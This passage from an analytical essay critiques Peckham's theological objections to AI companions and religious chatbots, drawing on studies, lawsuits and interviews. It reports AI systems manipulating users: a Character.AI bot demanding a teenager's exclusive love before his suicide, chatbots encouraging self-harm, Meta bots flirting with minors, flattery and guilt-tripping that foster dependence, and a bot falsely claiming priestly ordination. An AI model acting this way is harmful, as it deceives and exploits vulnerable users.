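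Danaher's argument also supports existing products less than it first seems to. He says it is unlikely that any robot or AI yet behaves as a human lover would, so Harmony fails his test as well as Peckham's. In the essay HotAir reposted as *Let's embrace robot relationships*, he answers the problem of control by pointing out that people once owned other people and learned that it was wrong. He suggests that we may come to think the same about owning robots that behave just like human lovers. Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* accordingly holds that such robots could have significant moral status. But a company cannot sell a lonely customer a robot that nobody may own and that is free to leave.

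The passage on HotAir is written for readers who don't believe that "biological tissue is magic" and don't firmly believe in mind-body dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. Peckham may not be one of these readers, since his 2025 paper describes human beings as having "a soul". That belief would let him reject Danaher's conclusion, but the argument would persuade only readers who share it.

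### A lower bar for friendship

Friendship may require less of a machine than romantic love does. In their conference paper *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) find no good objection in principle to friendship between people and AI. They define friendship as a relationship in which most interactions are rewarding and each party has positive intentions towards the other. On their definition, a friendship need not be physical or authentic, and it requires no particular feelings.

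They argue that friendship doesn't require feelings. A stoic friend may be more use to someone in grief than an emotional one, and people with depersonalisation disorder, who may feel very little, still value their friends and act to keep them. They don't see the inequality between a person and an AI as an obstacle either, since people with severe intellectual disabilities have real friendships with people without such disabilities. They cite users who have paid for the same chatbot for years as evidence that the interactions are rewarding. They think an AI can have positive intentions because a developer can give it the user's well-being as a goal.

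That last step is the part of the argument most open to objection. Munn and Weijers say that a con artist who befriends a victim is not a friend, however bad he feels about it, because his intentions are wrong. By the same test, an AI whose developer gave it the goal of keeping customers paying would not be a friend, and years of subscriptions are what one would expect from such an AI. Their definition is therefore compatible with Peckham's complaint about companies that exploit users' weaknesses. Munn and Weijers also settle part of the dispute by definition, because they call a relationship a friendship without asking whether it is authentic, which is the question Peckham and Wyatt raise.

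Some philosophers take positions in between. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree and argues that some degree of it with social robots is theoretically possible now. Ruby Hornsby argues in a thesis that some users are deluded in believing a robot is their friend, while others only imagine it as part of a game. She thinks the two cases raise different ethical concerns. Her distinction would improve Peckham's critique, because most of what he says about illusion applies only to the first group.

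The two sides mostly agree that AI companions shouldn't replace human relationships. Munn and Weijers value friendships with AI only so far as they don't replace or deter more valuable relationships. Danaher's *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) defends robots as a complement to human friends, even if they can't be friends of the highest kind. A researcher writing for the World Economic Forum (2021) lists abandoning human friends among the risks. Whether machines do replace human relationships is an empirical question, and Peckham's case would be much stronger if they did.

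### What Peckham thinks AI is

Danaher asks what difference there could be between a person and a machine that behaves like one. The book gives little basis for an answer because, as Wu complains, Peckham looks mostly at the effects of AI and never examines what kind of thing it is (its ontology).

In August 2023 Peckham described chatbots as statistical pattern-matching engines with "no intelligence at all". He argued that human reasoning includes abduction, the leap to a hypothesis that would explain puzzling facts, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. Nobody can program abduction, he said, because nobody has a theory of it. This assumes that engineers must understand an ability before a machine can have it, but language models learned to write fluent prose from examples, without anyone giving them a theory of how people do it. In another article that year Peckham was more careful, writing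 that the systems are not intelligent "depending on your definition of intelligence!"

By 2025 Peckham was relying on his claim that an artefact differs in kind from a person. The claim answers Wu's question, but he asserts it without arguing for it, and Danaher denies it.

Wu's criticism weakens Peckham's argument about Harmony more than his argument about his mother. Peckham needs to explain what a robot lover lacks in order to say that it isn't real. His worry about a son who stops visiting because a robot has taken over doesn't depend on that explanation, because the son would have become less caring even if the robot had a mind.

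## Chatbot companions and religious chatbots since ChatGPT

Peckham's worry about becoming the sort of son who leaves his mother to a robot is about habit, which has become central to his argument since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. His 2023 article on ministry deals mainly with what people believe about a chatbot that answers fluently. He turns to ordinary people who use one "day-by-day" and come to depend on it only towards the end. In his October 2025 paper, Peckham makes this the main question and asks how "our habits of use shape us", even when we use a chatbot for a good purpose.

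### How the habit forms

Peckham begins with companies' financial incentives. Google and Meta earn most when people spend a long time on their free products, because they sell advertising. He says companies therefore personalise chatbots and make them seem empathetic, so that people keep coming back until they depend on them. He quotes the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which put daily users at 500 to 600 million and called this "habit formation at an unprecedented scale".

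Peckham thinks habits matter because Christians become like Christ by repeatedly choosing virtue over vice. He cites the second letter of Peter, which urges readers to add self-control, steadfastness, brotherly affection and love to their faith. He asks whether AI companions encourage love of neighbour or sloth, self-indulgence and addiction. He uses "sloth" in the old sense of not caring enough to do what is right, which would include chatting to a companion all evening while a neighbour needs a visit.

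There is good evidence that companies design chatbots to encourage attachment. A researcher who signed up to the companion app Replika told Scientific American that within two minutes it messaged her "I miss you" and offered a selfie. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), lists other such features, including constant agreement, follow-up questions that prolong a conversation, and replies that make people feel guilty about leaving. Peckham's argument doesn't depend on advertising, because a company that sells subscriptions has the same reason to keep its customers attached.

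### Character.AI, Zuckerberg and Meta

Peckham writes that "recent studies" show Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, keeping users engaged five times longer than ChatGPT. His footnote cites a *Washington Post* article. The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025) gives the figure as four times. According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, the company's chief executive says users average 80 minutes a day, compared with 70 on Instagram and 84 on YouTube.

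Peckham is roughly right about the time people spend, but time alone doesn't show addiction. Someone making up a story with a character may go on for an hour, as people do with novels, while asking ChatGPT for a recipe takes a minute. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that in a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, only 15% used them every day and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. But most of the teenagers whom The Star's columnist interviewed said they spent several hours a day on Character.AI.

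Peckham also says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested chatbots could help with Americans' shortage of friends, and predicted that people would soon be "talking to AI throughout the day". These remarks come from different parts of Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg made the prediction while describing a voice assistant that answers questions as they occur to people, and brought up friendship later, when Patel asked how to keep relationships with AI healthy. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, but that AI would "probably not" replace in-person connections, which he thinks are better when people can have them. Peckham leaves out this reservation and goes on to describe a technocratic vision that "seeks to replace human relationships".

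Zuckerberg's number is doubtful too. Quartz traces it to a Pew survey in which 40% of American adults had three or fewer close friends and 38% had five or more, which would put the median at four.

Zuckerberg also said that when a designer thinks something is bad for people and they find it valuable, the people are usually right. This is a more direct challenge to Peckham, whose whole approach assumes that we can value things that make us worse. Patel doubted that TikTok users would say they are happy with the time they spend on it, which gives Peckham some support.

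Citing the BBC, Peckham says that Meta thought it acceptable for an AI companion to flirt with children until bad publicity made the company change its position. 404 Media describes a related episode in which *The Wall Street Journal* asked Meta why its chatbots engaged in sexual speech with minors, and a spokesperson accused the journalists of forcing "fringe" scenarios. That defence makes some sense if a determined tester pushed a chatbot into breaking the company's rules. It would not excuse a rule that allowed flirting with children, because someone at Meta would have had to approve the rule.

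### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. In Crisis Magazine's *A Grieving Mother's Call to Action* (2025), his mother, Megan Garcia, says the chatbot told him it loved him, begged him to put it ahead of all his other relationships and in the end encouraged him to leave his family and join it. She had seen him withdraw and found him counselling, but she learned about the chatbot only after he died.

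Peckham discusses the case under moral agency, as an example of uncertainty over who is accountable for what software does. He notes that Character.AI and Google claimed the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected free speech, and that the court let the case proceed. He expected the case to be an important test of accountability. In January 2026, however, the companies agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms.

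The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death or who was responsible. Peckham nevertheless states as fact that chatbots have coached vulnerable children to suicide. Garcia's account supports a weaker claim, that a chatbot sent a lonely boy messages demanding his exclusive love and made his situation worse. That claim fits Peckham's fears about relationships better than the point about accountability he uses the case to make.

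Chatbots' replies to suicidal users are a wider problem. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. If one of them mentioned thinking about suicide, the chatbot advised against self-harm just 56.4% of the time, and almost 10% of the time it encouraged or helped with it. These rates don't apply to ordinary users because the researchers chose people who reported harm. Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chats since 2025.

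### Users whom other people have hurt

Peckham concedes that people who have experienced hurtful or abusive relationships will "understandably" be drawn to a companion that responds with respect and apparent empathy. He then turns to Zuckerberg without saying what such people should do instead. Later he says real relationships are messy, and asks whether it is virtuous to escape into frictionless ones or to consult virtual therapists.

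That is a fair question to put to someone who finds his friends tiresome. But a husband's violence isn't messiness, and a woman who has left him is not neglecting her neighbour if she talks to a chatbot at two in the morning. Peckham could have applied his test by asking whether the chatbot later helps her to trust people again or becomes her reason never to try.

JCOTS cites several studies in which loneliness, depression or anxiety fell after people used chatbots, but the samples were small and most studies followed people for only days or weeks. In one study of chatbots designed to treat mental health conditions, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. Nearly 40% of American teenagers who had used AI companions told Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that they had used social skills from these conversations when dealing with real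 people. This is the opposite of what Peckham fears, though teenagers may not judge their own social skills accurately.

### Do companions make people lonelier?

In the trial most relevant to Peckham's claim about habit, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, working with OpenAI, assigned each person to personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* how participants' stated preferences for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI changed.

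| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fell by 10.3% | Rose by 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Fell by 5.4% | Rose by 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because the researchers chose the topics, the differences between the groups are evidence of cause and effect. A good experience with AI raises people's opinion of it as a confidant, which makes them more likely to choose it next time. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence. It is Peckham's argument about habit without the theology, and it doesn't require a companion app or a particularly lonely user. But the participants only stated a preference and may not have acted on it.

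The same trial is weaker evidence about loneliness. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that the heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence. But the researchers set a minimum amount of use and no maximum, so these people chose to use ChatGPT heavily, and may have done so because they were already lonely.

JCOTS also describes an experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people. Those who received uncritical affirmation from an AI found that later interactions with humans took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. This is close to a direct test of Peckham's worry about frictionless relationships, and the result supports him. It also suggests that flattery causes much of the harm, and a company could reduce the flattery without withdrawing the product.

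Surveys can measure how common these uses are but not how they affect people. Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Lonely people were overrepresented among them, but loneliness could be a cause or a result of this use. The Bennett School (2025) reports a British survey of 750 people in which about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. Only one in 50 said they had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person.

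JCOTS concludes that there is little evidence yet that chatbots cause emotional harm across the population, partly because the products change faster than researchers can study them. It still recommends legislation because some individuals have suffered extreme harm. Peckham could make the same precautionary argument. He has good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot can shift people's preferences within a month, but not that companions make most users lonelier.

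### The digital priesthood

Peckham's religious objection concerns trust as well as companionship. By 2023 people could ask chatbots trained on Christian material about the Bible or a sermon they had heard. More than 300 people attended a Lutheran service in Germany conducted by an avatar using ChatGPT. In his 2023 article, Peckham calls such tools a "digital priesthood". He means that they come between people and God, and that nobody can trace their words to a speaker who would take responsibility for them.

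In 2024 Catholic Answers launched a chatbot app called Father Justin. It claimed to have been ordained in Rome, and it heard confessions and pronounced absolution. Its makers changed the character to a layman within two days, as Watts and Wilks (2024) recount in *Spiritual Conversation with a Companion Machine*.

Peckham's main argument against delegating evangelism or counselling to a chatbot is the example of Jesus, who could have appeared all over the world at once but was born in a stable and worked mostly in Galilee. Jesus talked with one woman at a well, taught a small group of disciples and sometimes moved on when crowds were looking for him. Peckham infers that Christian ministry should be personal and embodied even when a machine could reach far more people. In 2025 he adds that disciples learn partly by seeing how their teacher lives, which a chatbot cannot show them.

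Taken strictly, the example of Jesus would also count against Paul's letters, printed Bibles and Peckham's own articles. Peckham's partial answer is that a book contains the thoughts of an identifiable person, while a chatbot puts together probable words from many sources. This makes accountability a better basis for his objection than physical presence. Engineers can partly meet that objection, and in the 2025 paper he prefers systems that give references for users to check.

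Peckham thinks dependence on chatbots can end in idolatry, as people use them every day, become dependent and addicted, and then put their trust in something they have made in their own image. But dependence alone isn't idolatry, since people depend on their glasses without worshipping them. The charge fits someone who asks a chatbot what God wants and stops praying or reading the Bible, but not someone who asks it where to find a verse.

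Fraser Watts, who writes about psychology and theology, and Yorick Wilks, who was a professor of artificial intelligence, are more hopeful. They suggest that a computer could lead people through structured practices, such as the Ignatian Examen (a prayer in which people review their day) or a five-step method for learning to forgive. They also imagine a personal spiritual companion that would remember its owner's life and beliefs.

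Wilks tested whether people would accept such conversations. In the first study, six churchgoers talked to what they thought was a computer, while a person typed the replies. Peckham's SUNDIAL team had used the same "Wizard of Oz" method. The churchgoers rated their interest at 6.3 out of 10 and the benefit at 4.8. Most said they could accept such a system as a priest or confessor.

In the second study, 34 of Wilks's Facebook friends talked to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and 13 gave feedback. They rated their interest at 6.8 and the benefit at 3.0, and only two clearly said yes to having it as a priest or confessor. Many seemed to be testing the software rather than looking for spiritual help. The samples are too small and too friendly to show much about churchgoers in general, but both groups rated their interest higher than the benefit. That fits Peckham's warning that an engaging chatbot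 may not be good for its user.

Watts and Wilks think people will still want a human spiritual adviser, rather than a computer, for wisdom, support and physical presence. They also accept that too much conversation with a machine could increase isolation, so they disagree with Peckham mostly about occasional help from a machine. A program that takes someone through the Examen resembles a printed prayer guide, and it is hard to see why Peckham should object to the program but not the guide.

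The personal companion is more troubling. Wiseman (2025), in *Generative AI Cannot Replace a Spiritual Companion or Spiritual Advisor*, argues that a good adviser must sometimes say what the seeker doesn't want to hear. A companion trained on its owner's values, and sold by a company that wants to keep him as a customer, is likely to agree with him. This is a stronger argument than Peckham's appeal to Galilee, and the experiment on uncritical affirmation makes it more plausible. Wiseman accepts that some people could use generative AI well in limited ways.

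Garcia's story illustrates the ministry Peckham wants to protect. She contacted Father Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist in Rome, only for information about AI companions. He answered her questions, as a chatbot could have, but he also saw that she was grieving and encouraged her to go back to Mass.

### Whether better AI changes the argument

In his 2025 paper, Peckham takes a low view of what AI can do. He says GPT-5 was little better than earlier models, stresses how often chatbots are wrong, and cites a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. His estimate is out of date. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that ran the study, has also found that the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly.

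Peckham's argument about relationships mostly still holds, because it never depended on chatbots performing badly. A companion with a better memory and better-worded replies would be harder to give up. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that AI's constant availability and steady quality make it harder to go back to friends who are sometimes tired or busy.

Peckham's case is weaker where it relies on chatbots' mistakes. He is suspicious of virtual therapists, for example, but JCOTS cites a 2026 study in which models trained for mental health support handled crises significantly better than general-purpose ones. If a chatbot's advice is good, he has to explain why someone shouldn't take it. He could reply that, however good chatbots become, asking a friend for advice also maintains the friendship.

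### What Peckham advises

Peckham tells people to disclose when they have used AI to produce something, and asks church leaders to think carefully before offering chatbots to enquirers. He thinks the most useful applications don't try to mimic human interaction, and he ends by suggesting that readers might "shun using some AI chatbot applications altogether". He doesn't say which ones, but romantic companions are the obvious candidates by his criteria.

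Avoiding companion apps would leave most of what worries Peckham unaddressed. JCOTS cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. Shi and colleagues describe how emotional use can begin with an ordinary task, as when a worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague and finds the reply comforting. In the trial, people who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences, which suggests it would be more practical for the worker to use ChatGPT for the email and take the complaint to a friend.
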